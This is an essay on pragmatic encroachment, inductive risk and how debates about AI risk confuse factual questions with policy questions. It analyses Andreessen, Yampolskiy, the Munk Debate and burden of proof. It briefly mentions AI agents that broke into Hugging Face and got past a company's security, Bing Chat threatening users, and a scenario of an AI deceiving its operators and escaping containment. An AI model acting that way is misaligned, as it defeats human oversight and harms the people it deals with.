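Purists can agree that the commuter should check before boarding. Fantl and McGrath report that Richard Foley distinguishes rational belief, which aims only at having accurate and comprehensive beliefs now, from responsible belief, which takes account of all a person's goals and her limited time. The commuter's evidence makes it just as rational for her as for the holidaymaker to believe that the train stops in Foxboro, but it would be irresponsible of her not to check. Keith Lehrer suggests that when a lot depends on a claim, people should be careful about vouching for it, even if they know it. Other purists think the commuter is less sure than the holidaymaker, and so doesn't believe the claim firmly enough to know it.

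We can also explain her behaviour without mentioning knowledge. Suppose both travellers are 95% confident that the train stops in Foxboro. It is worth spending a few minutes checking to avoid a 5% chance of a wrecked career, but not to avoid a 5% chance of a mild annoyance. This explains what each of them should do, but not why we are reluctant to say that the commuter knows.

A purist who thinks the commuter does know has to reject a step in Fantl and McGrath's argument. The obvious one is the step from knowing that an option is best to the conclusion that it is rational to take it. He can say that knowledge leaves room for a small chance of error, and that a small chance of something terrible can outweigh the likely benefit. But then he has to accept sentences like "I know this sandwich is safe for him, but I won't give it to him, because it might kill him". He could follow Lehrer and say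 that the sentence is true but that nobody in Sarah's position should say it. That seems a little too convenient, though the alternatives have odd results too.

The most obvious oddity of encroachment is that a person can gain knowledge without learning anything relevant. If the commuter gets a phone call cancelling her appointment in Foxboro, little depends on the train any more, so she may now know where it stops, even though the call was not about trains. *Pragmatic Encroachment*, a chapter defending the view against such objections, argues that opponents of the view face the same problem, because they must let the stakes affect other things that seem as stable as knowledge. Foley's responsible belief may be an example, since the same phone call would make it responsible for the commuter to believe the stranger.

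Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) offer a compromise in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*. They argue that the evidence sometimes permits a person either to believe a claim or to suspend judgement about it, and that practical considerations can then decide between the two. On this view, the commuter may suspend judgement because of the stakes, but they don't change which responses the evidence permits.

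### What people say when the stakes rise

Contextualists and defenders of encroachment have both appealed to the way people ordinarily talk about knowledge, so experimenters have tested whether the stakes affect it. Rose, Machery and colleagues, in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, gave 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries one of two versions of the bank story. In both, Bob says he knows the bank will be open on Saturday, and he turns out to be right. The researchers kept only the 3,530 people who correctly said how important the deposit was. When little depended on the deposit, 85% said Bob's claim to know was true, and when a lot depended on it, 82% did. On a stricter question, whether Bob knew or only thought he knew, 63% said he knew when the stakes were low and 58% when they were high. On the simpler question, only Spain, the UK and Japan showed a statistically significant effect,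 and it was small in each.

Other designs have produced larger effects. Ángel Pinillos asked participants how many times a student has to proofread an essay before he knows that it has no typos. The median answer was twice when typos didn't matter much and five times when they did. Rose and colleagues object that later experiments found the same effect after replacing "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes", so the result may have more to do with how people understand "has to" than with knowledge. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* compared two kinds of question in 17 populations across 11 countries. Stakes affected answers about how much evidence someone needs, but not answers about whether someone with fixed evidence knows.

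In *The Stakes Effect*, Shurakov (2025) repeated and extended an experiment by Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou on whether people would take back a claim to know. Participants imagined telling a colleague, "I know the bank will be open tomorrow", and then getting a phone call from their partner about one of three things: a sick child and dinner, an important bill that made the deposit urgent, or a sign saying that another branch no longer opened on Saturdays. They then said whether they stood by their claim. Another group imagined saying that the colleague knew. In a follow-up experiment, participants first chose whether to say "I know" or "I don't know", and only those who chose "I know" continued. Each figure in the table is the share of 100 people who took the claim back.

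| Subject of the phone call | Claim about oneself | Claim about the colleague | Claim the participant chose to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick child and dinner | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Urgent bill | 53% | 61% | 43% |
| Sign at another branch | 95% | 94% | 95% |

The results for the colleague are hard for Stanley to explain, since the bill is the participant's and the colleague has nothing to lose. Contextualists can explain them more easily, because on their view the speaker's situation can raise the standard. Shurakov also considers the results a serious challenge to purism. That may be too strong, because "Do you stand by that?" can sound like a request to vouch for the claim, and Lehrer would expect people to be more careful about vouching when an error would be expensive. Shurakov thinks Dinges and Zakkou have already answered this sort of explanation.

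None of these experiments directly tests Fantl and McGrath's argument, which doesn't depend on how people talk. But they do show that people sometimes take back "I know" without having learned anything new about the subject. If a company's spokesperson says that a model is known to be safe and withdraws the claim a week later, it would be sensible to ask whether she saw a bad test result or only found out how serious a failure would be.

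### A system that is 99% likely to be safe

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Deploying it gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses 999 if it isn't, while holding it back gains and loses nothing. (These numbers are invented too.) If q is the developer's credence that the system is safe, the expected value of deploying it is:

q − 999(1 − q)

The expected value of deployment is positive only if q, the developer's credence in safety, is above 99.9%. She should therefore hold the system back if her credence in danger is above the action threshold of 0.1%. Suppose that after careful testing her credence in safety is 99%. Deployment then has an expected value of 0.99 − 9.99, or −9, so she shouldn't deploy.

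On Fantl and McGrath's principle, she also isn't justified in believing that the system is safe, so she doesn't know that it is. Deploying it would be better than holding it back given that it is safe, but as things stand, holding it back is better. If more testing raised her credence to 99.95%, deployment would have an expected value of 0.5, and the principle would no longer rule out her knowing that the system is safe.

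A purist may say that she already knows the system is safe at 99% and still tell her not to deploy it, but he doesn't have to say that she knows. Many people think you can't know before the draw that your lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds, and a credence of 99% based only on the record of similar systems might fall short of knowledge for the same reason. But if her confidence comes from understanding the system and testing it in detail, a purist can reasonably say that she knows. He and the defender of encroachment then disagree only about how to explain the decision. The purist would have her say, "We know it's safe, but the remaining risk is too great", and the defender of encroachment would have her say, "We aren't releasing it, because we don't know that it's safe."

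On both views, her credence that the system is dangerous is 1%, so the danger is neither known nor probable. The principle doesn't hold in reverse, so she isn't justified in believing that the system is dangerous just because it is rational for her to act as if it were. Her ranking of the two options is the same as it would be if the system were dangerous, but this meets only one requirement for justification, and a claim with a probability of 1% lacks the evidence to meet the others.

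If deployment were the only choice that counted, a 1% credence that the system is dangerous would be enough to make holding back rational, so the threshold theory of belief would imply that the developer believes it is dangerous. Ganson's version avoids this because it requires a willingness to act on the claim in all or most circumstances, and the developer wouldn't accept an even bet that the system is dangerous.

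Encroachment has stranger consequences when stakes differ between people or change over time. A journalist who reads the same test reports as the developer but has no decision to make might know that the system is safe while the developer doesn't. If the board then cancels the project for lack of money, the developer might come to know it too. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, complains that philosophers have hardly examined what "stakes" means, and distinguishes the stakes of events, of knowledge and of actions.

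Fantl and McGrath's principle depends on the person's own preferences, so its hardest case in AI may be a developer who doesn't care about other people. If most of the 999 units of harm would fall on strangers and the developer counted only 5 of those units, deployment would look worthwhile to her at any credence above about 83%. The principle would then not rule out her knowing, at 99% credence, that the system is safe, but it would rule this out for a conscientious developer with the same evidence. A defender could reply that harm to others should count whether or not the developer cares about it, as it does in a regulator's calculation. But that would be a different principle from Fantl and McGrath's, and it would need its own argument.

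In a footnote, Fantl and McGrath accept that if being wrong would be infinitely bad, anything short of complete certainty rules out justification. Someone who regards human extinction as an infinite loss would then have to conclude that a developer could never know from testing that a powerful system is safe. This is a problem because the conclusion would be the same for a system that had passed every test anyone could think of, so we would learn nothing about the system from it.

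### Experts who have to weigh errors

Philosophers of science had a similar argument about stakes half a century earlier. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though evidence never completely verifies them. He argued that how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, considered together with the harm each error would do.

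Rudner was writing about accepting hypotheses, not knowing them, so a purist can agree with him. Fantl and McGrath note that Foley could treat Rudner's claim as one about responsible belief. Wavell objects that Rudner's argument covers only acceptance for social or medical purposes, and doesn't show that ethics affects acceptance when the aim is simply to advance knowledge. Aijaz and colleagues take a similar view of inquiry, in which neither side needs better evidence unless something practical depends on the answer.

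In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people combine that probability with the stakes of their own decisions. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions with very different stakes, so no single amount of evidence would be enough for all of them. For example, a finding that a model probably can't design a working virus may satisfy a school that wants a biology tutor but alarm a government that is deciding whether to let anyone download the model.

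Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so has already decided that the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey's defenders seem to be right when they answer that having a credence isn't the same as accepting a further hypothesis about it. Someone who is unsure whether it will rain can say how unsure she is without first proving that her number is right.

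Heather Douglas has a better response to Jeffrey. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and other work, she argues that scientists face inductive risk long before they report a result, because they must choose methods and decide how to describe ambiguous data. Her best-known example is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, in which pathologists examined the same liver slides on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour risks making dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and leaving it out risks the opposite. Any probability calculated from the slides therefore depends on how the pathologists classified the borderline ones.

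Evaluators of AI models have borderline cases too. Suppose they run 400 test conversations in which someone asks for help making a pathogen. The model gives clearly dangerous help in 6 of them, and another 14 are hard to classify. The rate of dangerous help is 5% if the evaluators count the unclear cases as dangerous and 1.5% if they don't. An evaluator who is mainly afraid of missing a danger will be inclined to count them. Reporting both rates, as Jeffrey would presumably prefer, works well for one choice. But a long evaluation involves hundreds of choices, including which questions to ask and how hard to try to get around the model's safeguards, and nobody can report the result under every combination.

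Douglas argues that in such choices values can affect how much evidence is enough, but must not take the place of evidence. An evaluator may reasonably ask for more tests before calling a model safe, because people could die if she is wrong. But her belief that the company needs regulating doesn't justify counting a harmless answer as dangerous.

If Rudner is right, an expert can't give an official a yes or no answer on whether AI is dangerous without deciding which mistake would be worse, and she should tell the official what she decided. Jeffrey would have her give credences in specific claims, such as that a particular model could help an amateur make a weapon, and leave the policy to the official. Douglas would also want to know about the judgements behind those credences. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues that science advisers can't avoid value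 judgements, partly because of how they have to report their results. If the official's form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", for instance, an expert with a credence of 3% has to decide which rating would do more harm if it were wrong.

Jeffrey's advice still seems the best starting point, because it helps prevent the official from counting the same harm twice. Suppose the expert's credence in a catastrophe is 2%, but she reports 10% because she thinks it would be terrible to underestimate the danger. The official has calculated, from how bad the catastrophe would be, that a measure is worth adopting if the probability is at least 5%. The official therefore adopts the measure, although the expert's real credence doesn't justify it. An expert who wants the official to be more cautious can say so and explain why without changing the number.

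### How much of the separation survives

Encroachment would blur the line between the two questions in one place, because whether anyone knows that a system is safe would depend partly on what they stood to lose. Whether the system is safe, and how probable that is, would still depend on the system and the evidence. A critic who says "you don't know it's safe" could then be right even if the developer had made no mistake about the evidence. If the developer is 99% confident, she could still reasonably ask whether the critic disputes that figure or only thinks it isn't high enough. More tests might settle a disagreement about the figure, but whether it is high enough depends on what could be gained or lost.

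A more radical version of this view says that high stakes can also change what credence a person should have. Ross and Schroeder cite Stanley as rejecting the usual view that practical considerations don't affect this. His position follows fairly directly if a person's evidence consists of what she knows and high stakes can take knowledge away. The developer's 99% confidence that the system is safe might depend partly on her knowing that the test logs are accurate. If she no longer counts as knowing this when a disaster is possible, she has less evidence that the system is safe, and her credence in danger should perhaps rise above 1%, although nobody has discovered anything about the system.

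The calculation for deploying the system would then be hard to trust, because the 999 units of possible loss would affect the probability as well as the payoff. Counting a harm twice is a mistake when an expert does it by exaggerating, and it is hard to see why it should be acceptable in a theory of knowledge. Even someone who thinks the stakes affect knowledge therefore has a good reason to keep them out of credences. The commuter can then decide to check whether the train stops in Foxboro without first settling whether she knows that it does.

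## How arguments about AI swap one question for the other

In public arguments about AI, people often answer one of the two questions and present that as an answer to the other. One speaker points out that nobody has proved a danger and concludes that governments should leave AI companies alone. Another shows that a proposed law would do harm and concludes that there was never much to worry about. Walton would count these moves among the dialectical shifts that obstruct a discussion. We can also write each one as a premise and a conclusion, and ask what else must be true for the conclusion to follow.

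| Premise | Conclusion | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. | We shouldn't take any precautions. | We should take precautions only against proven dangers. |
| Developers haven't shown that AI is safe. | AI is dangerous. | If AI were safe, developers would have shown it. |
| A catastrophe would be enormously bad. | A catastrophe is likely. | The worse an outcome would be, the likelier it is. |
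| The proposed policy would do harm. | The risk isn't real. | If the risk were real, the policy would do more good than harm. |

The added premises make all four arguments valid, so if the premises are true, the conclusions must be too. But none of the added premises is true as a general rule. The remaining question is whether a narrower version of each could be true and still make its argument valid.

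People insure their houses against fires that they don't expect, so they don't reserve precautions for proven dangers. Someone could argue instead that a particular precaution is so burdensome that only something close to proof would justify it. That would be a fair objection to the moratorium in the earlier example, which was better than licensing only above a credence of 90%, but not to external testing, which was worthwhile at 1%. A person who rejects every precaution has to argue that the probability of danger is too low to justify even the least burdensome one.

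Whether a developer's failure to show safety is evidence of danger depends on how easy safety is to show. Suppose developers of safe models publish convincing evidence of safety 80% of the time, and developers of dangerous models do so 10% of the time. If a developer publishes none, the odds that its model is dangerous rise to 4.5 times the prior odds, because 90% of dangerous models and only 20% of safe ones come without such evidence. A credence in danger of 10% should then rise to about 33%. But if nobody knows how to show that a model of this kind is safe, no developer will publish convincing evidence, and its absence should not change our credence. Failure to meet a very strict standard of proof is therefore weaker evidence of danger.

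Hardly anyone would say outright that terrible outcomes are likelier than mild ones. People who treat the severity of an outcome as evidence of its probability usually do so with a phrase such as "we can't assume it won't happen", which they first use as advice about planning and then treat as a forecast. A more plausible argument is that the abilities that would let an AI do enormous harm would also make it harder to control, so greater harm would also be more probable. That may well be true, but supporting it would require evidence about abilities and control, not about the size of the harm.

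The fact that an AI law is harmful doesn't show that AI is harmless, just as a treatment that kills patients doesn't show that they were healthy. The best way to repair the argument is to say that support for a bad law is a reason to trust its supporters less. If someone recommends a foolish remedy, we may reasonably doubt her judgement about the disease and give less weight to her word. But we have no reason to give less weight to any test results she cites if we can check them ourselves.

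### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in 2023 on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He describes the public conversation about AI as "shot through with hysterical fear and paranoia" and calls developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation". Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’...* that Andreessen wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. So he had lawmakers in mind even when he was arguing about facts.

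In part of the essay, Andreessen tries to show that the extinction claim is false by arguing that AI isn't alive, so it has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone. This does address the epistemic question, but not very well, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't alive and still worked persistently towards a result that nobody had asked for.

He also argues that people who warn about extinction aren't being scientific. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how we would know that we were "getting into a danger zone". He complains that they mostly reply, "You can't prove it won't happen!" If they do, he is right to object, because being unable to rule out a catastrophe doesn't make it likely. But his questions show at most that nobody has established the extinction claim. He then concludes that these people's beliefs shouldn't determine the law, and he recommends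 letting AI companies build as fast and aggressively as they can.

The argument that an unproved danger calls for no precautions depends on the premise that lawmakers should act only on hypotheses that scientists have tested. Governments don't follow that rule elsewhere. For instance, they stockpile vaccines against strains of bird flu that don't yet spread between people, although nobody can test the hypothesis that a particular strain will cause the next pandemic.

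The essay also contains a better argument. Andreessen expects enormous benefits from AI, and he fears that China will dominate the technology if America slows down. If he is right, restrictions have serious downsides and their action thresholds are high. He then only has to show that the probability of extinction is below those thresholds, not that extinction is impossible. He also argues that established companies would use regulation to shut out competitors, so even modest rules might do more damage than they seem to. These premises support his recommendations much better than the complaint about science does, but they count against some measures more than others. A ban on training would delay the benefits he expects, while a duty to report dangerous test results would hardly delay them at all.

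Andreessen comes close to treating a bad policy as evidence against the risk when he discusses the motives of people who warn about extinction. He writes that their position is "so non-scientific and so extreme", and already involves calls for violence, that he will question their motives as well. He was probably thinking of Yudkowsky, who had written earlier that year that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. How terrible an air strike would be has no bearing on whether a superintelligent AI would kill people. Perhaps Andreessen only means that extremists are unreliable sources. But someone who sincerely expected everyone to die would probably propose extreme measures, so the proposal is at least as consistent with sincerity as with a hidden motive.

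### A reconstruction by language models

Andreessen made a similar case in an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to turn the podcast's interviews into lists of premises and conclusions. In the first version, GPT-4.1 split 463 transcripts by topic. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then separately summarised the pieces and extracted the arguments, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and produced the final result. The models also marked each premise as stated or implicit. A September 2026 revision lays out Andreessen's argument premise by premise.

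In this reconstruction, he states four premises:

- Arguments for existential risk from AI lack testable hypotheses and predictive models, and nothing could falsify them.
- Claims like that are religious speculation, not science.
- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
- The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.

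The models supplied six more premises, including that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. The conclusion is that the arguments are "unfounded speculation rather than legitimate scientific concern".

This argument addresses only the epistemic question. None of its ten premises mentions a law or a restriction, so in the models' reconstruction of the interview, Andreessen doesn't go on to the practical question, as he does in the essay. The premise about contradiction is the weakest, because a brilliant lawyer can carry out a foolish instruction skillfully, and an AI might likewise be very good at pursuing a goal its makers specified badly.

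Truong and colleagues compare this with an interview in which Yudkowsky says to watch for the point when an AI can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get past security. They trace the disagreement to whether arguments like Yudkowsky's are testable and whether his account of an escape is coherent. Yudkowsky has had a better answer on testability since July 2026, because investigators have studied AI agents that got past a real company's security. His further prediction, that an escaped AI would improve itself until it could kill everyone, remains untested.

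The method probably makes speakers look more logical than they were. The models fill in unstated premises on the assumption that the speaker is coherent, so they will tend to repair a faulty inference rather than report it. About 96% of the arguments in the first version contained at least one implicit premise, and speakers left more than 90% of moral premises unstated. Two people checked a later round of the models' output and found nothing invented. Their check is reassuring about the summaries, but it doesn't show that Andreessen would accept the premises the models added.

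The models seem to have misclassified one pair of conclusions by treating a factual question and a practical one as the same. They labeled the conclusions incompatible but identified no premise on which the speakers disagreed. The economist Paul Krugman had concluded that current automation is not a different kind of threat from earlier shifts. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, had concluded that talk about controlling superhuman AI distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs. One person could consistently believe both, because Krugman was describing what is happening and Ng was saying what deserves attention.

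### Yampolskiy's sceptics and deniers

Yampolskiy presents the developer's burden as a practical demand, so it doesn't commit him to saying that any particular system is dangerous. Elsewhere in the same paper, he conflates the two questions when he uses the word "consensus". He says there is a broad consensus on the importance of devoting resources to making AI safe, and he cites open letters that thousands of people signed. He then defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". But a person can think safety research is worth paying for without thinking a catastrophe is likely. If the research were worthwhile at a 1% chance of catastrophe, someone who put the chance at 2% could sign such a letter. Calling a catastrophe unlikely therefore doesn't have to contradict the letters.

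Yampolskiy's definitions also treat some practical opinions as forms of disbelief. An AI risk sceptic, he says, may be someone who doubts that it is practical to devote resources to safety research, and people can be implicit deniers if they accept the science but fail to act on it. By this definition, an engineer who thinks AI is quite likely to kill everyone but does nothing, perhaps because she thinks nothing would help, may count as a denier. His list of more than 30 objections also mixes factual claims with opinions about what should happen. "Superintelligence is Impossible" is a factual claim, but someone could believe "Let the Smarter Beings Win" while fully expecting AI to replace us.

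This mixture does little harm while Yampolskiy is only cataloguing obstacles to safety work. He does use a separate term, "AI safety skeptic", for someone who accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can build safe AI. He also quotes Stuart Russell, who distinguishes people who deny that the problem is real from people who accept it but argue that we shouldn't try to solve it. The mixture matters more when Yampolskiy says that people should call out AI risk denial as they fight denial in history and medicine. That is a poor way to treat someone who accepts the evidence but thinks the money would save more lives elsewhere, though it may be reasonable for someone who ignores evidence.

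One objection on Yampolskiy's list is that AI will probably improve slowly enough to give us time to prepare. He replies that very fast improvement is likely, then says that nobody knows how fast it will be and that "it is prudent to be ready for the worst-case scenario". If he means this as an argument that fast improvement is likely, he is inferring how likely it is from how much is at stake. It is fairer to read him as saying that we should prepare for fast improvement even if slow improvement is likelier. This is a good reply to people who want to put off preparing, provided the preparations aren't too expensive, but it gives them no reason to change their estimate of the speed.

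Yampolskiy thinks the strongest argument against the sceptics is that somebody might build a dangerous AI on purpose, and that nothing could be done to stop them. This is a good reason to think some risk exists, although its size depends on what such a person could build. As evidence of the argument's strength, he mentions that a paper about it led senior researchers to contact its writers, because they were worried about the paper's effect on funding for AI research. Their worry suggests that they expected the paper to alarm people, but an alarming argument can be wrong. Yampolskiy treats concern about a paper's consequences as a sign that its argument is strong, which is roughly the reverse of dismissing a risk because a policy against it would be harmful.

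The inference from "not shown safe" to "dangerous" is easier to find in reconstructions of Yampolskiy's interview on the Fridman podcast. The first version concludes that superintelligent AI poses "likely catastrophic risks". It relies partly on a premise, added by the models, that such risks are unavoidable. The revised version concludes only that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, since a guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

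The difference between the two conclusions can be very large. If an AI had a 1% chance of a fatal failure each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. If the yearly chance were 0.001%, the chance over a century would be about 0.1%. Nobody could guarantee safety in either case. To conclude that a catastrophe is likely, Yampolskiy needs a reason to think that the yearly chance is closer to 1% than to 0.001%. He has possible reasons, such as his view that a single failure could be irreversible and that AI systems will modify themselves, but they need support beyond the lack of a guarantee.

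Like Andreessen, Yampolskiy questions his opponents' motives. He compares the AI industry with tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. A company's financial interest is a good reason to ask for its test data rather than take its word, but not a reason to think its model is dangerous, because a company with a safe model would also say it was safe.

### The Munk Debate

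Four researchers debated whether AI is dangerous before an audience in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* gives the motion as "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio argued for it, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it.

The motion is a loose factual claim. It doesn't specify a date or a type of AI. "Poses a threat" could mean that extinction is likely or only that it is possible, and these claims would need very different amounts of evidence. The motion also includes no recommendation about what anyone should do.

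Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, and that people should acknowledge the threat so they could deal with it. LeCun agreed that human-level AI might come in that period, but thought it would need methods other than large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He expected researchers to make it safe. In his later interview on the Fridman podcast, as Truong and colleagues reconstruct it, he compared this to jet engines, which engineers made safe by refining their designs over decades. Mitchell rejected the idea of an existential threat in the foreseeable future. She argued in both her opening and closing statements that discussing one was a dangerous distraction from current problems such as bias and misinformation.

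The speakers spent a good part of the debate on questions that the motion didn't ask, and both sides did this.

| What they argued about | Which question it concerned |
|---|---|
| Whether superhuman AI could arrive within 20 years | Truth, although the motion set no date |
| Whether large language models could lead to it | Truth, but about only one kind of AI |
| Whether researchers will make it safe | Truth, although the answer depends on what people do |
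| Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Practical |
| Which policies would be good or bad | Practical |

Arguments about timing are the easiest to apply to the wrong question. Whether superhuman AI will arrive in 10 years or 60 greatly affects how urgently a government should act. But if it would kill everyone in 60 years, the motion is still true, so Mitchell could have been right about the foreseeable future without refuting the motion. Bengio added to the confusion by sometimes talking as if the danger depended on superhuman AI arriving soon.

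LeCun is confident that AI will be safe because he expects researchers to make it safe. A village below sea level may be quite safe because engineers maintain its dyke. "The sea won't flood this village" is then a good forecast but a bad reason to stop paying the engineers. Similarly, LeCun could be right that AI won't cause extinction, partly because people listened to Tegmark and Bengio and worked hard to prevent it. He and his opponents could then agree on what will happen and on what researchers should do, but still vote differently on the motion.

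Mitchell's argument about distraction is practical, so it can't show that the motion is false. It also depends on her factual claim that no danger of extinction was in sight. If extinction had a 10% chance of happening within a few decades, discussing it would hardly be a distraction, even if it took some attention away from bias. Her complaint is much stronger if the chance is tiny. She argued for the factual claim separately, and the case against the motion has to rest on that argument.

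All four speakers and the moderator also turned to policy, often without saying so. Someone could accept everything Tegmark said about the threat and still oppose a proposed limit on training. But a listener who heard him describe the threat and then heard another speaker attack such a limit might have taken the attack as a reply to him.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* gives the result as a swing of 3% against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners although about 64% of the audience still disagreed with them. Munk Debates' *The Hub* (2023) reports that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. That doesn't follow from a net swing of three percentage points, because 10% might have moved one way and 7% the other. The vote also doesn't show which question people were answering.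 Some who voted against the motion may have thought extinction unlikely, while others may have disliked the policies they associated with the motion.

### "Might" and "tend to"

The dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a better example of people stating a claim clearly. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, host Spencer Greenberg tried to summarise the book's argument to Soares. He said we are creating things that have minds, and if they are very powerful and lack good intentions or values, "they might do things that greatly harm us, like kill us". Soares accepted this as the gist but made it stronger. He said that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

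The change from "might" to "tend to" makes the claim harder to support, and Soares does well to state it openly. He also describes how the disaster could happen, with powerful AIs using up what we need to live, instead of inferring its probability from its size. That mechanism would be no more or less plausible if only one village were at risk.

But Soares's sentence is still conditional. Suppose someone accepts that if people build a powerful AI that doesn't care about us, we have a 90% chance of dying. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that people will build an AI that powerful, and a 40% chance that it won't care about us if they do, her credence in the catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18%. If she put the chance of its not caring at only 5%, her credence would be about 2%. In either case, she would fully agree with what Soares told Greenberg. The book goes further by arguing that an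 AI built with anything like current methods almost certainly wouldn't care about us.

Barnett and colleagues dispute the truth of that part of the argument, since they think current models behave in recognisably human ways. Their further conclusion about public policy is easiest to defend as a response to the international halt to superintelligent AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because a government would need strong evidence for such an expensive measure.

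Other critics said that powerful countries would never voluntarily give up the most capable AI. This may be a fatal objection to an international halt, but it gives no reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. If they are right about the danger and these critics are right about the politics, the situation is worse than either side says, because countries will not agree to a halt they need.

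### A test for readers

Anyone who hears an argument about AI risk can check it for a swap in three steps:

1. State the claim. Write down what the speaker says is true, including which AI systems it concerns, what harm they would do and how probable the speaker thinks it is.
2. State the action. Write down who should do what, and by when. If the speaker doesn't recommend anything, the argument is only about truth.
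3. Ask which standard the speaker is using for each. How strong does the evidence have to be before we believe the claim, and how strong before we take the action? What happens if it falls short?

Someone who says "The labs can't show that their models won't kill us, so we have to stop them" could mean that the models will probably kill us, or only that nobody has ruled it out. "Stop them" could mean anything from delaying one release to banning AI research. If the speaker means that the models will probably kill us, his only evidence is the labs' failure to disprove it, which isn't nearly enough. If he means only that nobody has ruled it out, he may be right, but he still has to explain why that justifies the particular action he wants.

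The argument "Nobody has shown that these models will kill us, so the labs should carry on" has the same gaps. The speaker may be right that the evidence isn't proof, but she has to say how probable she thinks the danger is and why carrying on would be better than, say, another month of tests.

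## Which side must justify its policy, and when waiting is reasonable

Separating the claim from the action doesn't by itself favour caution. Suppose a government is considering a licence for large AI models, and nobody can say with much confidence what the licence would prevent or what it would cost. In that case, nobody has shown either that the models are safe or that the licence would help. The officials need some further reason to let one of these failures of proof decide whether to require the licence.

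People usually give one of four reasons for requiring one side to justify its policy: the harm could be severe or irreversible, a restriction would limit someone's liberty, one party creates the risk and holds the evidence about it, or one policy would change the status quo.

### Severe or irreversible harm

Opponents of precautionary AI regulation often cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle. But *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, points out that Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can determine. In those cases he thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense", and regulators need less evidence that the damage is probable. Another legal scholar, John McGinnis, thinks the case against regulating AI for existential risk is overwhelming,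 because regulation would get in the way of extraordinary benefits.

The severity of a possible harm already lowers the action threshold, so using it to justify an extra burden on developers would count it twice. Irreversibility is a separate reason for an extra burden, because it removes the chance to correct a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, after its release. A company that holds such a model back for a month can still release it afterwards. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a company that wants to publish a model's weights than from one that wants to wait.

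Restrictions can also have irreversible effects. If a limit on training delays a medical discovery, some patients will die before it arrives. Laws are also hard to repeal, and Bengio and colleagues warn that governments acting too early may entrench ineffective measures. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prefer whichever option leaves more room to change course, and a temporary limit may leave much more room than a permanent one.

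### Who creates the risk and who holds the evidence

A company that exposes other people to danger for its own profit seems to owe them a justification. This reason for putting the burden on the company is strongest when its own system might escape control. It is weaker when criminals might misuse the system, because restricting the company then also burdens someone who wouldn't commit the crime.

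The company also usually knows more than anyone else about its model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on which technical and institutional choices had led to them. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report design flaws by email, because the emails may help the other side in a later lawsuit. If outsiders have to produce the evidence of danger, a company can benefit from not recording that evidence or not looking for it.

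This is a good argument for making companies test their models and disclose the results. But the company doesn't always have the most evidence. A government's intelligence agencies may know more than any developer about how terrorists use AI, in which case the government should produce its evidence.

### Which status quo?

Many people think whoever wants a change should have to justify it. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, makes this kind of argument in a post that Casper and colleagues quote. He thinks governments should change the existing regulatory regime only once they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems.

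Casado treats the present rules as the status quo. But under those rules companies keep building more capable systems, so the world changes quickly. Someone could just as fairly say that the status quo is a world with the AI systems we have now. On that view, a company that wants to train a much stronger model is proposing the change and should justify it.

The present speed of progress is another candidate. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed a letter in favour of "pacing" AI development. Ball says he wants a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". He is asking companies to go faster than they are going now, but slower than he expects them to go otherwise.

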